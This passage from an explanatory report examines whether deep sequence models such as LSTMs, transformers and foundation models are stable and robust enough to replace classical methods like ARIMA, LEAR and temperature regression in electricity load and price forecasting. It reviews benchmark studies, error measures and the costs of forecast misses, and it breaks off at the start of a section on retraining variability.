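# Are deep sequence models stable and robust enough to replace classical statistical methods in energy forecasting?

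## What do energy forecasters do, and what would make one stable and robust?

Energy forecasters predict electricity demand, electricity prices, and the output of wind and solar plants. Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and many power stations need hours of notice before they can run. Utilities and traders therefore have to commit plants and money before they know how much power people will use. Forecasters have long used statistical models with an explicit formula. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed deep sequence models as an alternative. These are neural networks with many layers that take a sequence of past values and predict future ones. Their average errors are often lower, but whether a utility or trader could rely on them instead of the older models depends on several other properties, and which of those matter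 depends on what the forecast is for.

### The forecasts and their users

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026), a study of California's grid, links forecasts of demand, or "load", to the decisions they are used for. Forecasts one hour ahead support dispatch, which means telling running plants how much to produce. Forecasts four to six hours ahead support unit commitment, the choice of which plants to switch on. The day-ahead market needs forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead. Planners also use forecasts for months and years ahead to decide what to build. Most research on neural networks, however, concerns the short term, which *Energy Forecasting in Smart Grid Systems* (2020) defines as a few minutes to a few days.

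Price forecasters mostly predict the prices set in the day-ahead auction. Around noon, European generators, suppliers and traders submit bids for every period of the following day, and the auction then sets all of that day's prices at once. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, put the forecast horizon at 12 to 14 hours for the first period and 36 to 38 hours for the last. The project that links Europe's national auctions, SDAC (2025), switched from hourly to 15-minute periods for delivery from 1 October 2025, so forecasters now have to supply 96 prices a day instead of 24. Most published experiments still use hourly prices.

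A load forecast is usually an input to the price forecast, so an error in it can carry over into the price forecast. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues, 2022) points out that the load people later consume would be no better an input, because bidders act on the forecast, which is all they have at noon.

Wind and solar output depend on the weather, and the useful inputs change with the forecast horizon. For solar plants, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) lists sky cameras and on-site sensors for forecasts of the next hour, which operators use to control batteries and sudden ramps in output. Satellite images of moving cloud help from one to six hours ahead, for intraday trading and scheduling reserves. Day-ahead bids rely on numerical weather prediction, the physical simulation of the atmosphere run by weather services.

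*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting models on 54 energy datasets, lists users of forecasts besides the grid operator. They include local grid companies that want warning of an overloaded transformer, retail suppliers that buy power for their customers, and households that schedule a battery or a heat pump. A badly forecast hour harms some of these users much more than others.

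### What a miss costs

If a demand forecast is too high, the operator pays for fuel and plants it did not need. If it is too low, the operator has to run expensive fast-starting plants or buy emergency power, which Hong and Lee say often costs more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour. In the extreme case, the operator has to cut customers off.

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, several grid operators in the southeastern United States cut off more than 5,000 megawatts (MW) of demand in total. Power plant failures were a large part of the problem, but demand forecasts were also too low. PJM, which manages the grid for more than 65 million people, made an early forecast of the 23 December peak that was 14 percent below actual demand, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. Power Magazine reported that another operator's day-ahead forecast for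 the same date was as much as 11.6 percent too low. Utility Dive reported that operators' demand forecasts were more accurate during the cold of January 2025 than in the past.

Small errors on ordinary days also add up. Maciejowska and colleagues cite an estimate that a utility with a peak load of 5,000 MW saves about 1.5 million dollars a year for each 1 percent improvement in its day-ahead demand forecast. *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeats a British figure from 1984, that a 1 percent reduction in error saves 10 million pounds a year.

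Forecasting too high and forecasting too low cost different amounts, so the forecast with the smallest error is not always the cheapest to act on. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives a toy example. Generation costs $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and unserved demand costs $100 per MWh. Demand is equally likely to be zero or 2 MWh, so the best forecast by squared error is the average, 1 MWh. An operator who schedules 1 MWh pays either $10 or $110, an average of $60. Scheduling 1.1 MWh instead costs either $11 or $101, an average of $56. Some real operators add an upward bias like this by hand.

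The same gap appears in real forecasts. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) compared competition entries by the electricity cost of the schedules built on them. The cheapest schedule came from an entry with a less accurate forecast of net load (demand minus local generation). The margin was small, so this is weak evidence for any particular model, but it is a reason not to choose by average error alone.

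### The classical methods

Write $y_t$ for the value at hour $t$ and $\hat y_t$ for its forecast. The simplest serious method is the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the same hour of last week:

$$\hat y_t = y_{t-168}.$$

It costs nothing, and any model that cannot beat it is useless.

*Exponential smoothing* keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation, $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The forecast is the latest level, to which energy versions add a trend and daily and weekly patterns. *ARIMA*, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, goes back to work that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published in 1970. It predicts from recent values and recent errors:

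$$z_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i z_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j e_{t-j} + e_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is the series after differencing (subtracting an earlier value from each value to remove drift), and $e_t$ is the part of each value that the model did not predict.

Both of these work from the series' own past. *Temperature regression* brings in the main cause of demand swings, heating and cooling. A basic version, with $T$ in degrees Celsius, is

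$$\hat y = a + b\,\max(0,\,18-T) + c\,\max(0,\,T-18) + \text{calendar effects}.$$

Details such as time lags matter. Hong and Lee found that load in California correlated most strongly with the temperature three hours earlier (0.72), because buildings warm up slowly. A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, replaces the straight lines with smooth curves that it estimates from data: $\hat y = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{temperature}) + f_2(\text{time of year}) + \dots$. An engineer can plot each curve and see whether it makes sense.

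For prices the strongest widely used classical model is LEAR, the Lasso Estimated AutoRegressive model. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, published it as an open benchmark. LEAR is a separate linear regression for each hour of the day, with 247 inputs: 96 past prices (all 24 hours from one, two, three and seven days ago), 144 values from day-ahead forecasts of two other quantities such as load and wind power, and seven markers for the day of the week. Ordinary least squares would fit noise with so many inputs. The lasso therefore adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and for each hour $h$ it chooses them to minimise

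$$\sum_d \left(p_{d,h}-\hat p_{d,h}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{247}|\theta_{h,i}| ,$$

where $p_{d,h}$ is the price on day $d$. The penalty pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero, and in practice only a dozen or two inputs survive. Lago and colleagues also recalibrate the model every day, which means that they re-estimate its coefficients on recent data. They do so on four windows of history, from eight weeks to four years, and average the four forecasts. A lone network that nobody updates is not a fair opponent for this, and the reverse holds as well.

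This report counts LEAR as classical because its forecast is a weighted sum that anyone can write down. Some authors would class the lasso, which LEAR uses to estimate the weights, as machine learning.

### Networks that take a fixed list of inputs

Utilities have used small neural networks for forecasting since the 1990s. A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A network with no hidden layer and no nonlinear function is a linear regression.

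In a *feed-forward network*, information runs one way, from a fixed list of inputs to the output. The best-known network in price forecasting is a feed-forward network that Lago and colleagues call the DNN (deep neural network) and benchmark against LEAR. It has up to 241 inputs, two hidden layers, and 24 outputs, one for each hour of the day. The DNN is a deep learning model but not a sequence model, because yesterday's prices enter as 24 separate numbers and nothing in the design marks 5 p.m. as the hour before 6 p.m. People can easily overlook this distinction when they cite results. A win for the DNN over LEAR is evidence for nonlinear models with good inputs, but it provides little evidence about recurrent networks or transformers.

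### Networks that process a history in order

A *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, works through the history one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. Call the memory $c_t$. At each step the network computes a candidate $\tilde c_t$ for new content, along with three sets of "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the previous output $h_{t-1}$. Then

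$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the output. If some element of the memory tracks a heat wave, a forget gate near 1 will preserve it through a cool night. After the last time step, a final layer turns $h_t$ into the forecast. Earlier recurrent networks lacked the gates and had trouble learning from events many steps back, because the training signal faded on the way. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a lighter variant with one gate fewer.

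A *transformer* drops the step-by-step memory. It cuts the history into pieces, turns each piece into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a code for the piece's position, and relates all pieces to each other at once through an operation called attention:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned transformations of the vectors, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of pieces, the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and the result is a weighted average of the contents in $V$. For the piece covering this Monday morning, most of the weight might fall on last Monday morning, so the model doesn't need to carry that information through the 167 hours between. Doubling the history quadruples the number of pairs, which increases the computation.

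Transformers differ in what they treat as a "piece". Among those in Hong and Lee's study, PatchTST cuts each series into short stretches of time, while iTransformer treats the entire history of one variable as a single piece, so its attention relates load to temperature rather than one hour to another. The study also includes state space models, a newer type of sequence network. They carry a running state, as an LSTM does, and the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

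A *foundation model* usually has one of these designs, but its developers train it once on a very large collection of time series from many fields, often by hiding stretches of data and adjusting the model until it fills them in well. Obermeier and colleagues explain that to make a forecast, the model typically cuts the recent history into patches of, say, 32 time steps, turns each patch into a vector, and outputs a range of possible futures. Some models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, also accept covariates, which are inputs other than the series' own past, such as a weather forecast or a holiday marker. In zero-shot use, the user supplies up to a few thousand past values of a series the model was not trained on, and the model produces a forecast without changing its parameters. Optional fine-tuning continues the training on the user's own data.

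### Tree ensembles

A third family of methods uses decision trees and belongs to neither classical statistics nor deep learning. A decision tree splits the data by yes-or-no conditions (is the temperature above 25 degrees? is it a Sunday?) and predicts one value for each final branch. A single tree is crude, so forecasters combine many. A *random forest* averages trees that are each grown on a different random sample of the data. *XGBoost* adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees don't account for time order either, so the forecaster has to build inputs such as "load 24 hours ago" by hand.

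Tree-based methods have an excellent record. XGBoost and similar methods were part of every winning entry in the ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III, a competition to predict buildings' energy use. Obermeier and colleagues therefore use XGBoost and random forests as the benchmark for a foundation model, and they leave statistical models out of their experiment. Their results help compare neural networks with tree-based methods, but they can't show whether networks forecast better than a good GAM or LEAR model.

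### How forecasters measure error

Over $n$ hours, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac1n\sum_t |y_t-\hat y_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}.$$

NRMSE divides the RMSE by the typical size of the series, which for Obermeier and colleagues is the mean absolute value. Take four hours of demand in a small city and two forecasts of it, in megawatts:

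| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | RMSE | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | | | |
| Forecast A | 850 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Forecast B | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.10 |

A and B have the same MAE, but B scores worse when errors are squared because it is perfect for three hours and then 200 MW short at the peak. Maciejowska and colleagues advise reporting both measures, partly because regressions are usually trained to minimise squared errors and many networks to minimise absolute ones, so a single measure can favour one type of model. Load studies often also report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is unsuitable for prices because they can be close to zero.

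NRMSE allows comparison across series of different sizes, but a good value for a wind farm would be a very poor one for a national grid. In the FETS benchmark, the median NRMSE of Chronos-2 with covariates was 0.038 for the loads of countries and companies, 0.347 for wind and solar output, and 0.791 for single homes and small groups of them.

Many users need a range and not a single number. A quantile forecast at level $q$ is a value that the outcome should stay below a fraction $q$ of the time. Forecasters score it with the pinball loss:

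$$\ell_q(y,\hat y) = \max\bigl(q\,(y-\hat y),\ (q-1)(y-\hat y)\bigr).$$

Suppose the 90 percent quantile forecast for an hour is 1,150 MW. The loss is 90 if demand comes in 100 MW above that and 10 if it comes in 100 MW below. This asymmetry matches the costs above. When a missing MWh costs $C_u$ and a surplus one costs $C_o$, the cheapest level to plan for is the quantile $q^* = C_u/(C_u+C_o)$. An operator for whom shortage is nine times as costly as surplus should therefore plan for the 90 percent quantile.

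A one-sided measure can also make a bad forecaster look good. Hong and Lee retrained a transformer with a pinball loss that weighted the extremes heavily. The reserve, or spare capacity, needed to cover all but the worst 0.5 percent of shortfalls fell from 28.7 to 13.8 percent of the forecast. Most of this apparent gain in safety came from forecasting too high. The central forecast, which an operator would schedule, went from 109 MW too high on average to 1,862 MW too high.

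### What "stable and robust" means

In everyday use the two words run together. For a forecaster they break down into five questions, each with its own kind of experiment.

1. *Does the model give the same result after someone trains it again?* A regression on the same data returns the same coefficients. A network starts from random weights, and its tuning also involves chance. When Lago and colleagues tuned their DNN four times, they got four different networks and could not tell from the validation data which was best.
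2. *How fast does the error grow with the horizon?* In Hong and Lee's test an early Chronos model, used zero-shot, missed load by 2.1 percent one hour ahead and by 7.6 percent a day ahead.
3. *How much does the forecast for a given hour move as new data arrive?* Say that successive forecasts for 6 p.m. tomorrow run 1,000, 1,080 and 990 MW from one model, and 1,000, 995 and 990 MW from another. The final error is identical, but the first model may have caused an operator to start a plant and then cancel it.
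4. *How much history does the model need?* A new solar farm has no record to train on. Small models tend to do better on short records, and pretraining is an attempt to get around that limit.
5. *What happens when the world or the inputs go wrong?* The data may shift away from what the model was trained on. California now has more than 17,000 MW of solar panels on customers' premises, which hollow out midday demand on the grid a little more each year, and a storm can do something similar overnight. Or the world may be normal and the inputs faulty, with a dead meter or a weather forecast that fails to arrive.

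A low average error settles none of these, because it is usually measured on one trained copy of the model (or a handful), over one stretch of history with mostly ordinary days, with complete and cleaned inputs, and often with all horizons pooled. It leaves out retraining and revisions and gives rare conditions almost no weight. If a network's error is 2 MW lower than a GAM's in every ordinary hour of a year but 500 MW higher during a single 24-hour storm, its total error is 17,472 MWh lower over the 8,736 ordinary hours and 12,000 MWh higher in the storm, so it has the lower MAE. Statistical tests of accuracy would not change this, since they test whether a difference in average error could be due to chance.

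The problem also occurs with real data. Two of the state space models that Hong and Lee trained had nearly the same average error on the same California data, 3.84 and 3.86 percent, but the first needed a reserve of 17.5 percent and the second 12.8 percent. Part of the gap comes from bias, since the first model forecast too low on average and the second too high. An operator who saw only the average errors could not have detected the bias or the difference in reserves.

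### What "replace" means

How well a network must do on the five questions depends on what it is meant to take over. In the most demanding sense of "replace", the utility retires the old model and uses only the network. The network must then do acceptably on all five questions at once, even on the worst day in ten years, because there is no fallback.

A network could instead become the main model while a classical one keeps running as a fallback. This can work even if the network is somewhat fragile, as long as somebody notices in time when it goes wrong. Missing inputs are easy to detect, but a plausible forecast that is 10 percent too low is much harder to catch, and a large disagreement between the two models may be the only warning.

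The third possibility is that the network becomes one of several models whose forecasts are combined. If one model is 60 MW too high and another 40 MW too low, their average is only 10 MW too high, so a network can improve the combination without being the best model, as long as its errors differ from those of the others. Combining forecasts is already normal practice. In the price track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition, the top two teams both used variants of a method that weights the point forecasts of several models to produce quantiles. The requirements for a network are lowest in this role, but if it fails badly during a storm, its error will still affect the average in proportion to its weight.

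## Are neural networks more accurate in ordinary conditions?

In price forecasting, neural networks are usually a few percent more accurate than classical statistical methods when both have good inputs and daily updates. The published margins can be far wider in demand forecasting, but a wide margin often means that the network was compared with a weak method. Much of the best evidence also comes from feed-forward networks, so it applies only indirectly to deep sequence models.

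### Five price markets

Lago and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier comparisons contradicted each other. Researchers with a new method, whether statistical or a neural network, tended to test it against simple methods of the other kind and find theirs more accurate. Of the 28 deep learning papers on electricity prices that the team found from the preceding five years, one used a single day of test data and several used four weeks or less. Four weeks can easily miss holidays, or days when several power stations are down for maintenance at once.

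The benchmark covers Nord Pool (the Nordic countries), an Illinois zone of PJM, Belgium, France and Germany. Each dataset spans six years, and the last two, which fall between 2015 and 2018, are used for testing. LEAR and the DNN have the same candidate inputs, past prices and day-ahead forecasts, and both were refitted every day. The table compares the average of four LEAR models, each fitted to a different window of history, with the average of four separately tuned networks. Errors are in euros per megawatt-hour, or dollars for PJM.

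| Market | MAE, LEAR | MAE, DNN | Difference | RMSE, LEAR | RMSE, DNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 1.74 | 1.67 | −4.1% | 3.36 | 3.33 | −0.9% |
| PJM | 3.01 | 2.78 | −7.8% | 5.13 | 4.64 | −9.6% |
| Belgium | 6.14 | 5.82 | −5.2% | 15.97 | 16.13 | +1.0% |
| France | 3.98 | 3.91 | −1.8% | 10.68 | 11.74 | +9.9% |
| Germany | 3.61 | 3.44 | −4.7% | 6.51 | 6.00 | −7.9% |

On absolute error the network wins everywhere, by 2 to 8 percent. To see whether chance could explain this, the team took the difference between two models' total errors on each day $d$,

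$$\Delta_d = \sum_{h=1}^{24}|e^{A}_{d,h}| - \sum_{h=1}^{24}|e^{B}_{d,h}|,$$

and applied the Giacomini–White test, a standard check on whether such differences are larger than luck would produce. The average of the DNNs was significantly more accurate than every other model in all five markets.

The results are more mixed on squared error. LEAR wins narrowly in Belgium and clearly in France, the two markets where Lago and colleagues describe price spikes as very common. This is partly because LEAR is trained to minimise squared errors and the DNN absolute errors, so spikes have more influence on LEAR's forecasts. Lago and colleagues prefer absolute error because a trader's costs usually rise in proportion to the forecast error. That seems right for a trader who buys a steady quantity every day, but less so for one who could be ruined by a single spike.

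Averaging forecasts matters about as much as the choice of model. In Nord Pool, the best single network has an MAE of 1.72 and the best single LEAR 1.95, a gap of 12 percent. Averaging shrinks the gap to 4 percent because LEAR improves far more than the network does. In France, the LEAR average, at 3.98, beats all four single networks, which range from 4.12 to 4.29. Either model can therefore come out ahead in France, depending on which one is averaged.

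The network also needs more computing time. On a laptop of the time, refitting took 1 to 10 seconds for one LEAR model and 2 to 5 minutes for one network. Lago and colleagues put the overall difference at 30 to 100 times. The four-network average took 8 to 20 minutes a day, plus about a day of computing for each initial tuning run. The daily run is fast enough for a once-a-day auction, for which the team suggests a limit of 30 minutes to an hour. The extra time would matter more to a firm that needs forecasts within seconds.

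At the time, Lago and colleagues saw no sound evidence that LSTMs or other more complex networks would do better than their feed-forward one.

### A linear model inside the network

Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, bring the record closer to the present and to sequence models. They forecast German day-ahead prices with a model that adds up three parts, or branches:

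$$\hat{\mathbf p}_{d+1} = \mathbf b + L(\mathbf x_d) + W\mathbf h_d + A\mathbf k_d, \qquad \mathbf h_d=\max(0,\;U\mathbf h_{d-1}+V\mathbf x_d+\mathbf c).$$

$\hat{\mathbf p}_{d+1}$ holds the next day's 24 prices, and $\mathbf x_d$ holds the inputs, which differ slightly between branches. $L$ is an ordinary linear regression for each hour, with about a dozen inputs: recent prices, weekday markers, forecasts of load, wind and solar output, and the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits. $\mathbf h_d$ is the memory of a simple recurrent network without the gates of an LSTM. $\mathbf k_d$ is a second memory that works the same way but without the $\max$, which makes it linear. Ben Amor and Ziel call this branch a Kalman filter, after a classical method for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements, but their version leaves out that method's treatment of uncertainty.

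The regression is meant to leave the network less to learn. Suppose an extra gigawatt of wind usually lowers the price by 2 euros, but by 6 euros when the price is already near zero. The regression captures the usual slope from the start, so the network only has to learn the exception. A network on its own starts from random weights and has to build the whole relationship, including the linear part, from many nonlinear functions. Ben Amor and Ziel therefore set the regression's coefficients by least squares first, then train all three branches together. Tuning selected 53 hidden units per branch for this hybrid, compared with 110 for the recurrent network alone, and total computing time was 10 hours instead of 15.

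This division of labour does not last through joint training. Ben Amor and Ziel report the regression's coefficients before and after joint training for several dates in the test period. On standardised data, the average coefficient shrinks from −0.51 to −0.09 for wind and from 0.32 to 0.04 for load. The signs stay sensible, but the other two branches now account for most of the forecast. The regression seems to act mainly as a good starting point, and its final coefficients leave most of what drives the forecast unexplained.

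The test runs from January 2022 to January 2025, with daily refitting. These are the main results, in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Model | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 50.6 | 78.1 |
| LEAR, with fuel prices added | 23.0 | 35.9 |
| DNN, with fuel prices added | 19.7 | 31.9 |
| Linear regression alone | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| Linear recurrent branch alone | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| Recurrent network alone | 18.5 | 29.8 |
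| Plain average of regression and recurrent network | 17.6 | 28.6 |
| Hybrid of all three branches | 17.6 | 28.4 |

The headline gain of about 11 percent compares the hybrid's RMSE with that of the DNN, the better of the two published benchmarks. But the linear regression also beats that DNN, by 3 percent, so the hybrid leads the best simple linear model in the study by about 8 percent. It leads the plain average of two separate forecasts by only half a percent, a difference that is not significant under the Giacomini–White test. In 2024 the averages were slightly more accurate than the hybrid. Combining a linear and a nonlinear forecast improves accuracy, but joining them inside one network adds little further accuracy. It does save computing time, since the two separate models take about 21 hours according to Ben Amor and Ziel.

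It is doubtful that much of the gain comes from reading a sequence. Ben Amor and Ziel used tuning to set how many past days each recurrent network should read, from one to seven, and tuning selected one day for every model. A recurrent network that reads a single step has nothing to carry forward, so it works much like a feed-forward network. The recurrent network's lead over its purely linear counterpart, 29.8 against 30.4, was also too small to be significant. The length of the training window mattered most in tuning, and their analysis attributes about 87 percent of the variation in error to it. This may partly explain why LEAR, whose windows Lago and colleagues fixed in advance, does so badly here against a regression with far fewer inputs.

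The DNN's lead over LEAR also depends on the inputs. Without fuel prices, LEAR's RMSE rises from 35.9 to 38.3 and the DNN's from 31.9 to 32.2, so the lead widens from 4.0 to 6.1.

### Six deep models and no linear one

Elashhab, Papineni and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Cross-Border Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested a wider range of networks on the same market for all of 2024. Three are sequence models in the narrow sense: an LSTM, a standard transformer and Mamba, a state space model. The Temporal Fusion Transformer combines an LSTM with attention. The other two, N-HiTS and NBEATSx, consist mainly of stacked feed-forward layers, each fitting what the earlier ones left unexplained.

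With near-default settings, and with past prices and calendar markers as inputs, the Temporal Fusion Transformer had the lowest error, an MAE of 21.7 euros. The LSTM reached 24.9 and the standard transformer 26.9, barely better than the 27.9 from repeating the previous day's prices. After the team tuned four of the models, N-HiTS had the lowest error at 18.8, and the standard transformer still had the highest at 22.2. When the team trained the same four on other European markets, without any German data, and tested them on Germany again, the standard transformer had the lowest error at 18.5.

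The model that had ranked last now ranked first, with no change to its basic design. Elashhab and colleagues conclude that the tuning budget may explain much of its earlier deficit, since they had allowed the lighter models up to 30 tuning trials and the transformers only 10. They also warn against reading much into the final order. All four models finished within about a euro of each other, and the team did not repeat the runs with different random starting weights or test the differences for significance.

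The study by Elashhab and colleagues is thin evidence on replacing classical methods, because its only baselines are repeated past prices and a formula based on gas and carbon costs. It doesn't test LEAR or any other regression. A rough comparison with Ben Amor and Ziel suggests that such a model could have been competitive. In one of their experiments, the hybrid had an MAE of 13.0 on the same market from January 2023 to January 2025. The periods overlap only partly, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of more than 5 euros between the two studies is hard to attribute to architecture when the best deep models differ by so little. Ben Amor and Ziel refitted daily and had forecasts of wind, solar output and load for the day in question, and forecast wind had the largest coefficient in the linear regression. Elashhab and colleagues used load and generation figures only from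 earlier days, if at all, and their training data ended in 2023.

### What an ARIMA baseline leaves out

Studies of load forecasting often use ARIMA as the classical benchmark. *From ARIMA to Attention* (Veluru, Marella and Erukude, 2026) compared it with an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the history forwards and backwards) and a transformer on hourly load from part of the PJM grid. For forecasts of the next 24 hours, the mean absolute percentage error was 8.2 percent for ARIMA, 4.5 and 4.2 percent for the two LSTMs, and 3.8 percent for the transformer. At face value, the transformer more than halved ARIMA's error.

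However, the type of ARIMA matters. Veluru and colleagues describe a model with the three basic settings, $p$, $d$ and $q$, and no seasonal terms. Such a model forecasts one hour ahead, treats that forecast as data, and repeats. By the twentieth hour it relies largely on its own output, and the forecast tends to flatten out unless the model has many lags. The networks received all 24 hours of the previous day and predicted all 24 hours of the next one together, so they could learn to start from yesterday's curve and adjust it. A seasonal ARIMA can also use yesterday's curve, and a seasonal naive forecast copies an earlier one. Without either in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement from 8.2 to 3.8 percent comes from the transformer's attention and how much comes from using the daily pattern in demand.

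None of the study's four models used weather data, either. Suppose a city has an average load of 3,000 MW, and each degree above 18 adds 40 MW of air conditioning. If today's high is 25 degrees and tomorrow's forecast is 32, a temperature regression adds 280 MW to tomorrow's predicted peak, more than 9 percent of the average load. A transformer given only past load can't anticipate that increase. Veluru and colleagues name temperature and holidays as the next inputs to add, which temperature regressions and GAMs have long used. The study's result is decent evidence that networks extrapolate a load curve better than a basic ARIMA, but it didn't compare networks with the classical models a utility would have to give up.

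### How preparing the data can decide the ranking

A comparison can also handicap the networks. *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Xing and Kaheh, 2026) tested five models on identical inputs: a random forest, LightGBM (a fast relative of XGBoost), an LSTM, a transformer and a Temporal Fusion Transformer. The data were hourly demand with weather and calendar information from 2021 to 2023, with the last six months used for testing. Each hour was one row of a table, with the load one hour, one day and one week earlier in separate columns. The random forest and LightGBM did well, but the three deep sequence models did badly.

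Identical inputs sound fair, but a single row is a natural input for a decision tree and a poor one for an LSTM, whose whole design is for reading a series of rows in order. So Xing and Kaheh trained the same LSTM again with the data arranged as sliding windows. For a forecast of hour $t+1$ from one day of history, the network now received

$$X_t = [\,x_{t-23},\,x_{t-22},\,\dots,\,x_t\,],$$

with the weather, calendar and load values of all 24 hours in their proper order. They report that this cut the LSTM's RMSE by about a factor of ten. Extending the window from a day to a week lowered it by another 18 percent, presumably because the network could then see the same weekday in the previous week.

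The tenfold drop in error is probably overstated. For the one-week window, Xing and Kaheh report an RMSE of 0.0024 and an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.97. These imply that the load had a standard deviation of only about 0.014, which is very little for a series that is supposed to run from 0 to 1. A change of scale between the two experiments might therefore explain part of the drop. It is still plausible that the longer window reduced the error, and this undermines any study that ranks trees first after giving an LSTM one row at a time. But the result doesn't show that the LSTM would have ranked first, because Xing and Kaheh left the windowed version out of the ranking and did not try the same change on the two transformers.

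The choice of prediction target can matter as much as the choice of inputs. In *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, Bansal (2026) trained an LSTM, a transformer and LightGBM on electricity demand in Chandigarh, India, with weather data, and tested them from March 2024 to June 2025. One version of each model predicted the load itself, and the other predicted the change from the last known load, which Bansal then added to that load to get the forecast. ARIMA uses the same differencing step. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors.

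| Model | Hour ahead: level | Hour ahead: change | Day-ahead average: level | Day-ahead average: change | 24th hour: level | 24th hour: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 5.57 | 2.67 | 7.81 | 8.43 | 8.38 | 8.97 |
| LSTM | 5.67 | 2.55 | 8.10 | 8.09 | 7.28 | 7.15 |
| Transformer | 6.96 | 3.50 | 7.06 | 7.65 | 7.47 | 6.88 |

For forecasts one hour ahead, differencing roughly halves the error of all three models. It lowers the error of the LSTM and LightGBM by about 3 percentage points each, while their errors differ by only about a tenth of a point. If a researcher applied differencing to only one of the two, that model would appear far more accurate.

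Predicting the change from the last hour before the forecast simplifies the task much less a day ahead, because load at 6 p.m. tomorrow is more closely related to load at 6 p.m. today than to load in that last hour. It makes LightGBM less accurate throughout. It also makes the transformer less accurate on average over the 24 hours, although more accurate at the 24th hour.

### The linear challenge to transformers

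In 2022 Zeng and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* They proposed a deliberately simple model called DLinear. It splits the recent history into a smooth trend, which it gets from a moving average, and a remainder, and forecasts each with one linear layer:

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = W_1\,\mathbf x_{\text{trend}} + W_2\,\mathbf x_{\text{remainder}}.$$

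Zeng and colleagues found that DLinear, a model with no attention and no nonlinear function, generally had lower errors than the specialised transformers of the time on common long-horizon benchmarks, including one of electricity consumption by several hundred customers. They also shuffled the order of the input values and found that this often did little harm to the transformers' accuracy, which suggests that those models made little use of the order.

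Later the same year, the PatchTST paper reported that its transformer had lower errors than DLinear on most of the same benchmarks, so the 2022 result does not mean that transformers can't beat a linear model at this task. It did show that several well-known transformers had been published without anyone comparing them with a one-layer linear model. A new transformer deserves no credit until someone has made that comparison.

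Not every study runs this check. Veluru and colleagues discuss the objection and answer that PJM load is volatile enough for the transformer's advantages to show, but they did not test DLinear or any similar linear model. The long-horizon benchmarks also supply only past values and no weather forecasts, so neither the transformers nor the linear models compared on them resemble a utility's temperature regression.

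### Tree ensembles as the other candidate

Even a network that beats a utility's regression in a fair test isn't worth installing if a tree ensemble would do as well with less effort, and tree ensembles have done well in forecasting competitions. Besides their success in the ASHRAE contest, gradient-boosted trees (the family that includes XGBoost) featured in the winning entries for both wind and solar power at the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014. A team using GAMs won that year's load track. These contests took place before most current deep sequence models existed, so the results set a high standard but can't show whether a recent transformer would meet it.

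Bansal's experiment is a more current test, since the trees and the networks received the same variables and both could use differencing. One hour ahead, the LSTM's error is 2.55 percent and LightGBM's is 2.67 percent, which is close to a tie. For the day ahead, Bansal compares the transformer's 6.88 percent error with LightGBM's 7.81 percent, but the first is the error at the 24th hour and the second is the average over all 24. On the 24-hour average, the better transformer still leads LightGBM, with an error of 7.06 percent, while the better LSTM falls behind with 8.09 percent. At the 24th hour, both networks are more accurate than LightGBM. LightGBM needed only an ordinary processor, whereas the networks trained on graphics cards. These results would give a utility in Chandigarh good reason to try the transformer for day-ahead forecasts, but little reason to prefer the LSTM to the trees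 unless it cared mostly about the last hours of the forecast.

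## Does a network give the same forecast when it is trained again?

A retrained network gives a slightly different forecast, and the size of the change depends on which steps are repeated. If a forecaster retrains a network with the same settings, its average error usually changes by no more than about 3 percent in published tests. If the forecaster also searches for the settings again, the error can change by up to 10 percent, which is more than most of the gaps between networks and LEAR. Averaging the forecasts of several networks reduces this variation considerably, and the networks that had lower absolute errors than LEAR in all five of Lago and colleagues' markets were averages of this kind.

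### Where the randomness comes from

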